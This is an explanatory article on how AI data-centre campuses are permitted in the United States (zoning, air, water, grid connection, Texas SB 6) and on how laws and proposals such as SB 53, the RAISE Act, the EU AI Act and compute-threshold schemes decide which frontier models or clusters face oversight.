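# Licensing and permitting of frontier AI training compute and deployment capacity

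## What has to be approved before a large AI cluster can run

Frontier AI models, the most capable general AI models of their time, run on very large groups of specialised chips. A single site can draw as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes. A company that wants to build one needs approval from several bodies, including the county that controls land use, the state agency that regulates air quality and the utility that runs the power lines. Researchers, campaigners and some legislators want to add permits that cover the AI models themselves. As of late 2026, the United States requires many permits for land, air, water and power, but no statute requires a company to get permission before training a frontier model.

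### Clusters, training and deployment

A cluster is a group of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one job. The most demanding job is training, in which the chips make a model by processing huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusting the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training requires close links because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Deployment means running the finished model for users. Each request uses only a small number of chips, so a company can spread copies of a model over many sites. The same chips can usually do both kinds of work, and an operator can switch a hall from deployment to training by changing the software.

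Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Operations per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a group of chips can work, so it is a suitable unit for deployment capacity, the computing power available to run finished models. Megawatts (MW) measure the electrical power a site draws.

A 500 MW campus could perform 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the amount that several American laws use to identify a frontier model, in under five days. This rough estimate assumes that each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 2 kilowatts and sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which are round figures for recent hardware. The campus would then hold 250,000 chips and run at 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

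Megawatts are the easiest of these quantities to check from outside but the least reliable guide to computing capacity. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide to federal permits, *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), computing equipment uses roughly half or more of a data centre's electricity, and cooling uses up to another 40%. Two campuses with the same grid connection can therefore differ considerably in how much they can compute, and the age of their chips adds to the variation.

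### Permits, and the weaker instruments beside them

A permit, or licence, is official permission that a company must get before starting an activity, and the authority can refuse it. Registration means joining an official list, and notification means telling the authority about a particular event or plan. The company may go ahead once it has sent the information required for either. Disclosure means publishing information or giving it to the state. In an audit, an outsider checks a company's conduct against a standard, usually after the activity has started. Failing to meet any of the last four duties can lead to heavy fines, but none of them requires the company to wait for approval.

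Independent review here means that people who neither work for nor depend on the applicant examine an application before the decision, and that their objection can change the outcome. A state engineer who reads a developer's noise study and can recommend refusal meets this definition. It excludes the consultant whom the developer pays to write the study and an auditor who arrives a year after launch, however rigorous the audit.

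### One 500 MW campus and its approvals

The owner of a hypothetical 500 MW campus on private farmland in an eastern state wants a connection to the high-voltage grid, on-site gas turbines to carry part of the load, and diesel generators for emergencies. Running at full power all year, the campus would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours, or 2.5% of what all American data centres used in 2023, according to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service.

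**Land use.** The owner first seeks approval from the county or town. Agricultural zoning seldom allows a data centre, so the local board typically has to rezone the land or grant a special-use permit after a public hearing. Board members consider noise, building height, traffic, distance from houses and fit with the local plan, and they can reject the request. The projects can be very large for a rural board to review. One Pennsylvania proposal that the Congressional Research Service describes could put 18 buildings on 700 acres. Voters have also begun to restrict data centres directly, passing more than 40 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

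Before construction, the owner of a cluster with on-site diesel generators or gas turbines needs an air pollution permit, called a New Source Review permit, under the federal Clean Air Act. A state or local agency usually issues it under a plan that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. The agency examines how much pollution the equipment could emit. Backup diesels that run only in power cuts normally count as minor sources. Large gas turbines can make a site a major source, which faces stricter rules, and stricter still if the local air already fails federal standards. A major source also needs an operating permit, which typically must be renewed at least every five years.

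Many data centres have never gone through this process. Virginia had more than 660 data centres in November 2025, and its environmental agency listed 184 existing New Source Review permits associated with them, most for backup diesel generators. The agency had issued operating permits for only two data centre projects. By that record, the imaginary campus's turbines would make it unusual, though less so as more developers build their own power plants.

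**Water.** The local water utility, or in some states a water agency, decides whether the campus may take the water it wants for cooling, considering supply and other users. Discharging polluted water into a river requires a separate permit, which sets limits and requires monitoring. In most of the country, the state issues this permit under authority delegated by the EPA. Filling a wetland or stream requires a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, except in certain waters in Michigan and New Jersey, where the state decides. The state must also certify that any discharge under a federal permit will meet water-quality rules, which gives it a say in the federal decision.

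**Grid connection.** A campus that draws several hundred megawatts usually connects to the transmission system. The transmission provider, or the local utility if it owns the equipment, studies whether the new load would endanger reliability and what must be built to prevent that. The process is more like a contract negotiation than a permit hearing, but the campus cannot draw grid power until the provider agrees. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no federal standard for connecting loads, although federal rules require studies for new power plants joining the transmission grid. Some states, including Texas, have written their own rules.

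**On-site generation.** Federal law leaves most decisions about where to build power plants to the states, so a state body, often the utility commission, decides whether to approve the turbines. The local utility studies how they will connect to the grid. A gas pipeline needs state approval if it stays within the state, or a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) if it is interstate. If the owner had chosen a reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have had to license it. Contracts for power can also need approval. In 2024, FERC rejected a change to the Pennsylvania Susquehanna nuclear plant's agreement with the grid operator, which an Amazon data centre needed in order to take power directly from the plant.

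A campus on federal land would also need authorisation from the agency that manages the land. No single federal permit covers the whole project. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the federal role depends on a project's location and equipment, and a project with grid power, small diesel generators and no wetlands might have very little federal involvement. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would modify federal permitting, but Crowell & Moring noted later that month that the bill still had to go through amendment and a final vote.

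None of these approvals requires the applicant to say which models the campus will train or serve, or even whether it will hold one frontier training run or ten thousand unrelated business customers. The county reviews noise and truck traffic, the air agency reviews nitrogen oxide emissions, and the utility reviews power demand. Grid engineers do have some reason to care about the workload, but only because a large training run can make thousands of chips raise and lower their power draw together. If the operator later switches from serving models to training them, the switch doesn't reopen any of the approvals unless the load, the emissions or the buildings also change. Under American export law, officials do consider who will use AI chips, but only when the chips or access to them cross a border.

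### What the laws on frontier models require

Legislators have regulated the models through the companies that develop them. Statutes in California, New York and Illinois all reserve their heavier duties for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, compares the three statutes, and two articles titled *New York RAISE Act*, one in the National Law Review and one in The Paypers, add details on New York.

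| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Around release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework and transparency report | Critical incidents reported within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same, plus registration of large developers | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in the gravest cases; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
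| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; framework and audit duties start January 2028 | Safety framework and transparency report | Incidents within 72 or 24 hours; yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act | Duties on model providers apply since August 2025 | Technical documentation and a public summary of training data; for the largest models, notification, testing and risk reduction | Serious incidents reported to the authorities |

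A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Illinois act defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A transparency report accompanies a particular model and gives facts such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Companies must report incidents such as theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and loss of control that leads to death or injury.

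New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as The Paypers reports, and can act against large developers that fail to register. But a company that has completed its registration does not need the state's consent before it trains or releases a model. In *Trust but Verify*, a multi-author report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) presents California's decision not to require prior approval as deliberate. AI changes quickly and companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims and gather material for later policy. A permit system would have required agreement at the start on what is safe enough.

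Illinois comes closest to outside scrutiny. From 2028, large developers and their auditors may not have a financial interest in each other, and a developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general can request a copy of the report itself. The auditor is independent but checks the company yearly rather than reviewing an application. Developers do not have to apply for approval, and no release has to wait for the audit's result.

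The European Union's AI Act goes further in requiring a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. This threshold is lower than the American one. The Commission can therefore learn of a very large training run before it ends. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. However, the Act does not require providers to get approval before training.

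### The voluntary federal review

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

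The examiners would be independent of the company and would see the model before release, which is more than any of the state laws offers, but the order does not give them the power to refuse release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out gaps in the design: a major developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short to find the danger.

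Whether the review is voluntary in practice is disputed. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the action on Fable 5 as a ban on foreigners using it, while the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that it forced both models out of public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

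The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, concludes that the framework is now a licensing system in all but name. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's piece, made a similar case in the legal journal Lawfare, so the two pieces are not independent sources. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that the government had still not published the framework. The events are better documented than the Center's conclusion, since OpenAI described the request in its own announcement and the Congressional Research Service records that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. These events show that the government can hold back a release when it chooses, but they don't establish that every frontier release now needs consent, and outsiders cannot tell while the rules are unpublished. The order's disclaimer limits only what that section authorises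 and leaves older powers, such as export control, unchanged.

The White House Accord of September 2026 adds promises by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it too is voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because the companies would choose and pay the auditors, these audits would fall short of independent review.

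### Whether anyone needs permission to train

As of early December 2026, the United States does not require a permit for AI models. None of the three state statutes requires one, and the executive order disclaims any such requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created a mandatory permit without authority from a statute. Bills are pending. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one that would require NSA review before deployment. That bill was still before House committees in November, and it would let a company finish training a model without approval.

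China comes closest to requiring a licence, but for public launch rather than training. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an official filing from providers whose public services could sway opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators have treated the filing as a condition of public launch, which makes it similar to a permit. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover training itself. China has continued to issue AI rules since 2023, so it is less certain whether China requires permission to train than whether the United States does. The EU's AI Act has no such requirement. This evidence is not enough to conclude that no country requires permission to train.

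## Deciding what triggers a permit

A law requiring permits for frontier AI would first have to define which projects need one. Legislators could set the threshold by total training operations, operations per second, number of chips or megawatts. These measures become known at different times and to different people. A utility learns how many megawatts a site will draw when the owner asks for a connection, often long before anyone decides which model to train there. Only the developer knows how many operations a training run will take, and it may not be sure of the number until weeks before the run starts.

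### What each measure shows and who can check it

Total training operations describe the model more closely than the other measures do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains two ways to calculate them. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve (typically 20% to 60%). The model estimate multiplies the number of active parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and by six. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two to process the token and four to work out the corrections. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a more detailed count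 gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Near a legal threshold, a gap that large can determine whether a developer has to apply. For example, one method could give 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 1.26 × 10²⁵, on either side of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is 1.07 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

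Developers can make both estimates before training, but not very far ahead. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be confident in them once it has committed its chips and fixed its configuration. In different passages, they say this happens anywhere from a few days to four weeks before the run. That is enough time to notify a regulator but leaves the regulator very little time to review an application, so a permit law would have to make developers wait or have the regulator decide based on rougher plans. A cloud provider can check the hardware estimate against its own billing records, but this check is weaker if the provider and the developer are close partners or the same company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism in existing regimes for confirming the training compute that developers report.

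Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken total operations to the distance a car has travelled, so operations per second would be its speed. If a law meant to set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but left out "per second", a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, would cross it within a week. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an A100 performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in that time. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 of the newer H100 chips.

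An inspector can calculate a cluster's speed before it starts up, using the list of chips and the manufacturer's data sheets. The law would need to name a number format, because chips typically run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the same cluster could exceed the threshold in only one of the two formats. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, added a networking condition, so a cluster had to exceed both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second between machines. This condition excludes chips too loosely connected for a large training run. A speed trigger doesn't depend on how long the cluster runs or what it runs, and a developer may stay below it by spreading work over several smaller clusters.

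A trigger based on the number of chips takes advantage of the industry's concentration. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, note that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need and that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. An authority could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the site. It would have more trouble tracking chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified facilities holding only 15% of the total. A plain count also treats old and new chips alike. If the law corrects for this by converting every chip into H100 equivalents, the count becomes a speed trigger in another unit.

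A megawatt trigger could use the power figures that the utility, the county and the air agency already see before construction. Satellites can help find undeclared sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW. However, a data centre that hosts company email with no AI chips can exceed a megawatt threshold, while a small hall of the newest chips may not.

### The figures in law and in proposals

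In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, proposes figures for both training and running models. The table lists them alongside figures from laws and other proposals.

| Figure | Source | Status and effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, training | EU AI Act | In force; presumption of systemic risk, with notification |
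| 10²⁵ FLOP, training | Keep the Future Human | Proposal; registration |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, training | California SB 53 | In force; safety framework and disclosure |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, training | Executive Order 14110 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025; reporting |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, training | California SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, training | Keep the Future Human | Proposal; prohibition above this figure |
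| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, cluster | Lowest speed that Koopmanschap and Barten list | Proposal for an international agreement |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, cluster | Keep the Future Human | Proposal; regular remote permission to keep computing |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s, cluster | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked with the rest of the order; reporting |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s, inference | Keep the Future Human | Proposal; prohibition above this figure |
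| 16 H100 chips | Chip count that Koopmanschap and Barten list | Proposal for an international agreement |
| 20 MW, site | US Department of Energy | Proposed in October 2025 for federal grid-connection rules |
| 75 MW, site | Texas Senate Bill 6 | In force; grid-connection rules for large loads |

Both megawatt figures concern the grid rather than AI models. The proposals with the lowest figures are also the most restrictive.

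### Converting between the units

The Nvidia H100 is a convenient common measure because it peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit format. On that basis, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is about 100 chips, 10¹⁸ is about 1,000 and 10²⁰ is about 100,000.

If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling, a 20 MW site can hold about 14,300 chips (20,000 ÷ 1.4). At 40% utilisation, they perform 14,300 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 5.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁵ operations in 1.75 million seconds, or about three weeks. A cluster of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need about eight years at the same utilisation. These estimates are rough, and the 20 MW site would take between two and six weeks if utilisation were anywhere from 20% to 60%.

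Newer chips change the result. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in wide use in 2026, peaks at roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the same format, and 2 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable allowance. At 40% utilisation, each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the figure used in the earlier calculation for a 500 MW campus. A 20 MW site would hold 10,000 of these chips and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days.

| Trigger | With H100 chips | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | With Blackwell chips | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
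|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 chips, 0.14 MW | 8 years | 40 chips, 0.08 MW | 8 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 chips, 1.4 MW | 9.5 months | 400 chips, 0.8 MW | 9.5 months |
| 20 MW | 14,300 chips | 20 days | 10,000 chips | 12 days |
| 75 MW | 53,600 chips | 5.4 days | 37,500 chips | 3.1 days |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 chips, 140 MW | 2.9 days | 40,000 chips, 80 MW | 2.9 days |

Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes ten times as long in every row. With each generation of chips, a site can do more computing before it reaches a megawatt trigger, while the amount allowed under a speed trigger stays the same and fits on a smaller site.

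Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which would draw about 23 MW on these assumptions. A 20 MW trigger would have only just covered that cluster, although the training compute for the model was nearly four times the EU's threshold. China's DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That cluster would have drawn about 3 MW, far below either megawatt trigger, but it would have exceeded 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Erben and colleagues identify xAI's Memphis site as the first to reach 100,000 H100s, in July 2024. That made it the first known single installation to reach the order's cluster trigger, about nine months after the trigger was set.

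The 10¹⁷ threshold makes more sense as a precaution than as a way to catch a frontier training run on one cluster, for which it looks far too low. A hundred clusters of that size working together could reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month, and better methods may reduce the computation that a dangerous model requires. But a cluster at the threshold needs only about 100 chips, which fit in a few racks and draw about one-seventieth of the power at which satellites can reliably detect a site. An authority using this threshold would depend on sales records, inspections and informants to find anyone who didn't apply for a permit.

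### Why a fixed figure ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so models trained just under a fixed threshold become more capable each year. This is a reason to lower the threshold. Computing also gets cheaper and training runs get larger, so more developers cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at about $7 million, using what they call an optimistic rental price, and cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. They would also raise the threshold if models above it turned out to pose little risk, but a growing number of capable attackers would be a reason to keep it low.

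Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ because they expected 10²⁵ to catch more models than the Commission could examine. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ ranged from 25 to 2,007 across three dates up to August 2026. Such a wide range is a better reason to review the threshold often than to choose any particular number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly, and notes that the Commission can already change the EU's threshold without full approval from Parliament. Erben and colleagues also consider setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would then adjust automatically, but developers couldn't plan around it, and a leading company could shift it by choosing what to disclose. Under a permit system, an unexpected change could stop a run that was lawful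 when it began, so a regulator would have to publish changes well in advance and protect runs already under way.

**Reinforcement learning.** Developers used to get most of a model's ability from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. They now add a good deal through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning, the training that follows, then usually took about 1% as much compute, though they acknowledged that improvements after pretraining could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, advised counting all compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, and noted that DeepSeek's R1 had used about 20% of its training compute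 after pretraining.

The choice of what to count matters most when a model generates its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move and only 10¹¹ to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the work. Erben and colleagues include the search, but to reduce paperwork they would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for it. R1's post-training is at that limit, so the exemption could leave out the stage that gave the model its reasoning ability.

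**Computation at inference.** Inference is the use of a finished model to produce answers. A model can do better if it reasons for longer or picks the best of many answers, and neither adds to its training total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training when the model answers in one pass but perhaps only 10²⁴ when it can use more computation at inference. These figures are illustrative, but if they were right, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would have that capability and fall below every training threshold now in law.

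In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that laws built on pretraining scale could lose their effect just as risks grow. He relies partly on reports, which he acknowledges are disputed, that the largest developers were getting smaller gains from pretraining. His concern doesn't depend entirely on them, because inference can add capability whether or not pretraining has slowed.

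*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a single score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute would match another's score by using ten times as much compute at inference. Such a score is difficult to use for permits because users can often choose how long a model reasons, and they do so after release. Erben and colleagues exclude inference from thresholds for developers because, they argue, others adopt these techniques downstream. This reasoning suits models that anyone can download, but it is weaker for the many models that developers run on their own service, where one company controls both training and inference.

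**Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which costs far less than training the large model. In a commissioned study, Erben and colleagues would count the computation the large model uses while it guides the training, but not the computation that produced the large model. They would also leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material written by an AI model) if other developers could reuse the data. They admit that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so a developer near the compute threshold has conflicting guidance on whether to include it.

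### Counting everything behind an output

Aguirre addresses distillation and inference by counting all the computation that contributed to a result. He starts from one output of a model and asks which earlier computations could have changed it. He calls these computations the compute causal graph. They include the computation that produced the output, the training of the model and the preparation of its data. If another AI model made some of that data, the count continues back through that model. It stops wherever a human has made a significant change to the material.

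He derives three quantities from the graph. Training compute is all the computation that went into the model, and output compute is all the computation that went into a given output, including training. The inference compute rate is the additional computation between one output and the next, divided by the time between them.

Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and then distils it into a small one with 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the 10²⁴ operations plus whatever the large model used to guide the small one, a total that could easily stay below the EU's threshold. Aguirre would also count the large model's training, which brings the total to at least 5.01 × 10²⁶, far above the threshold. His method closes this loophole, but it treats the small model as being as significant as the large one, even if the small model learned only one narrow skill.

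The method is also hard to audit. Much online text now comes from AI models, and a strict count would add the compute used to train every model whose unedited output is in the data. Erben and colleagues doubt that an auditor could reliably tell whether a dataset contains synthetic material, let alone which model wrote it. Aguirre does allow approximations. For a model trained on human-made data, he accepts the total that developers usually report, and for steady inference he uses the speed of the cluster that runs the model.

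This last approximation creates a problem for permits on deployment. A service with a million customers could occupy a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s even though each customer's stream of answers uses a tiny part of it. The service reaches his proposed limit if the whole cluster's speed is counted, but is far below it if each stream is counted separately. The choice of measure determines whether the limit restrains one very powerful system or any popular product, so a statute that adopted the figure would have to define what counts as a single series of outputs.

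### Compute as a first filter

The main argument for a training-compute threshold, made by Heim and Koessler, is that it is useful early and costs little to apply. Training compute roughly tracks capability, and developers can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and a developer that reduces it without changing its methods gets a weaker model. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Pistillo et al. and Erben et al. likewise favour a threshold that selects models for closer examination. Heim co-authored all three works, so their views are not fully independent.

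None of them regards compute as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler say that more compute correlates with better prediction, better prediction with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but each only loosely. The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further in a 2024 critique, which Erben and colleagues answer point by point. She argues that small models increasingly outperform larger ones, that nobody has given a scientific reason for the 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ thresholds, and that any fixed threshold goes out of date. She also objects that the rules don't explain how to count the compute used by modern techniques and that they neglect data quality and optimisation.

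Erben and colleagues respond to the charge that the numbers are arbitrary by arguing that the threshold need only pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models and can be adjusted as the market changes. Their two estimates and counting rules help with measurement, although doubts about distillation remain. For small but dangerous models, they rely on the Commission's power to classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. That power is a good safeguard for duties on finished models. It helps much less if developers need a permit before training, because the evidence for classifying a model usually comes from testing it, and by then the developer has trained it without a permit.

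Most of this literature defends thresholds for notification and testing, where a mistake means some extra paperwork. Heim and Koessler themselves advise attaching less burdensome and less final requirements to cruder measures. Regulators could still use a compute threshold to determine who must apply for a permit, provided that they decide who gets one by reviewing other evidence. Examiners would have no model to test before training, but they could look at the developer's security, its record with earlier models and its plans for stopping a run that goes wrong.

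Permits for deployment capacity need a different trigger, since the number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure how much computing power a company has for running its models. Ansari finds that the training thresholds in the EU Act, the revoked American order and the UK's emerging rules don't cover inference. The order's separate cluster trigger did cover computers that serve models, because it was based on a cluster's capability, regardless of its use. Of the four measures, operations per second fit this purpose best, and a county or utility can use megawatts as a rough early check. The law would still have to say whether to count an operator's data halls in different states together or separately.

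## Getting the site and the power approved

In the United States, whether a big cluster gets built depends largely on land and electricity. A refusal by the local government or the grid operator can stop a project that already has money, chips and customers. Both approvals became harder to get in 2026. Texas halted new grid connections for data centres in August, and in November voters in ten states considered local limits and approved nearly all of them.

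### Building as of right or by vote

A zoning ordinance divides land into districts and lists the uses each one allows. If the list for a district includes data centres, a developer can build one there as of right. Planning staff compare the drawings with written standards on matters such as height, noise and distance from the boundary, and they must approve a plan that meets them. Neighbours can complain, but no elected board votes on the project.

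On other land, such as the farmland chosen for the hypothetical 500 MW campus, the developer needs a rezoning or a special-use permit. Staff write a recommendation before the public hearing. Elected officials then vote, and they have wide discretion over a rezoning. They can refuse it to preserve the farmland, even if the design breaks no rule. They can also bargain for a smaller building or quieter cooling fans. The process can take many months, and the developer often has to commit money to the land before knowing the outcome.

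Residents of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, used this process to stop a $900 million data centre that Smartland Energy proposed in 2025. They filled public meetings and challenged the approval procedure, and the company withdrew its zoning request. This is one side's account, from a resident who runs the campaign group Farm Action and is quoted in Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. If the zoning had allowed data centres as of right, Smartland would not have needed to make the request.

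Local governments can change whether developers may build data centres as of right or need a hearing and a vote. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, allowed them as of right in several districts until March 2025, when its board began to require hearings and a vote. Such a change doesn't always apply to projects already under way. Under the doctrine of vested rights, a developer that has won certain approvals, or in some states has begun substantial work, may finish under the old rules. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a briefing for developers and investors, notes that state law often protects approved projects in this way. Limits on new sites can also help companies that already own large ones. The briefing reports early signs that sites with approvals and power are gaining value because new rivals will find it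 harder to build.

Zoning matters less in much of Texas, where counties generally cannot zone land outside city limits. A developer on such land may face no land-use vote, so public bodies can delay a large cluster mainly through the grid connection and any environmental permits.

### A 500 MW request under Texas Senate Bill 6

If the owner moves the 500 MW campus to Texas and asks to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves about 90% of the state's demand, the owner must satisfy a state statute, a Public Utility Commission rule and ERCOT's own procedures. The statute, Senate Bill 6, has been in force since June 2025 and requires the commission to write connection standards for large loads. The commission adopted its main rule on 18 September 2026.

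The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* applies the standards to customers seeking a new or expanded connection that would bring the total load at a single site above 75 MW. The 500 MW campus is well above that threshold, which the commission may lower if it finds this necessary.

**Site control and duplicate requests.** The statute requires the owner to show a right to the land through ownership, a lease or another legal interest that the commission accepts. The owner must also tell the utility about any similar request elsewhere in Texas if approval of that request would lead it to change, delay or drop this one. These duties exist because a developer can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets the first good offer, so one project may appear in the queue several times. The disclosure duty covers only requests in Texas, so a company choosing between Abilene and a site in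 Ohio doesn't have to disclose the Ohio request.

**Fees and security.** The statute requires a flat fee of at least $100,000 for the first screening study, and a further fee if the customer later asks for more capacity. It also requires a financial commitment towards new transmission equipment but leaves the amount to the commission. Without that commitment, a utility could build lines and substations for a customer that never arrives and recover the cost from its other customers.

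In March 2026 the commission proposed charging developers a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt and requiring the same amount in security, according to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026). A developer that shrank or abandoned its project would have lost about 80% of the security. For the 500 MW campus, the fee and the security would each have been $25 million. Developers and utilities both raised concerns. Utilities would have had to subtract the money from the investment on which they earn a return.

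The commission then softened the rule, dropping the non-refundable fee and extending the deadlines for starting to draw power, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), a secondary account, adds that the study charge is a flat $100,000 and that a customer can fall 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. If that is right, a developer could hold 500 MW for two years past its own start date while another project went without that power.

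Under the earlier process, the utility studied each connection request separately. Compute Law Blog's *Texas ERCOT market and large-load connections for AI data centers* lists tests of power flow under normal conditions, short circuits, and grid stability after a disturbance. As requests multiplied, engineers had to keep repeating studies whose assumptions had changed. In June 2026 the commission approved Batch Zero, a single group study for loads of 75 MW or more.

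Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) describes how the framework divides applicants into three groups. ERCOT includes the most committed projects in its grid model and does not ration their power. It studies a second group, whose members have shown site control and posted security, and divides the remaining capacity among them. All others must wait for a later batch before they can draw power. Before the pause, ERCOT planned to announce the allocations in April 2027 and finish a transmission plan that autumn.

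A project in the second group gets two figures, one for the power it may always draw and one for its full request. If the campus were guaranteed 300 MW, the owner could use the other 200 MW only by obeying ERCOT's instructions to cut consumption or by pairing the campus with its own generation. Because a training run can save its progress and resume later, a training cluster may cope with interruptions better than one that has to process customers' requests immediately, although idle chips still cost their owner money.

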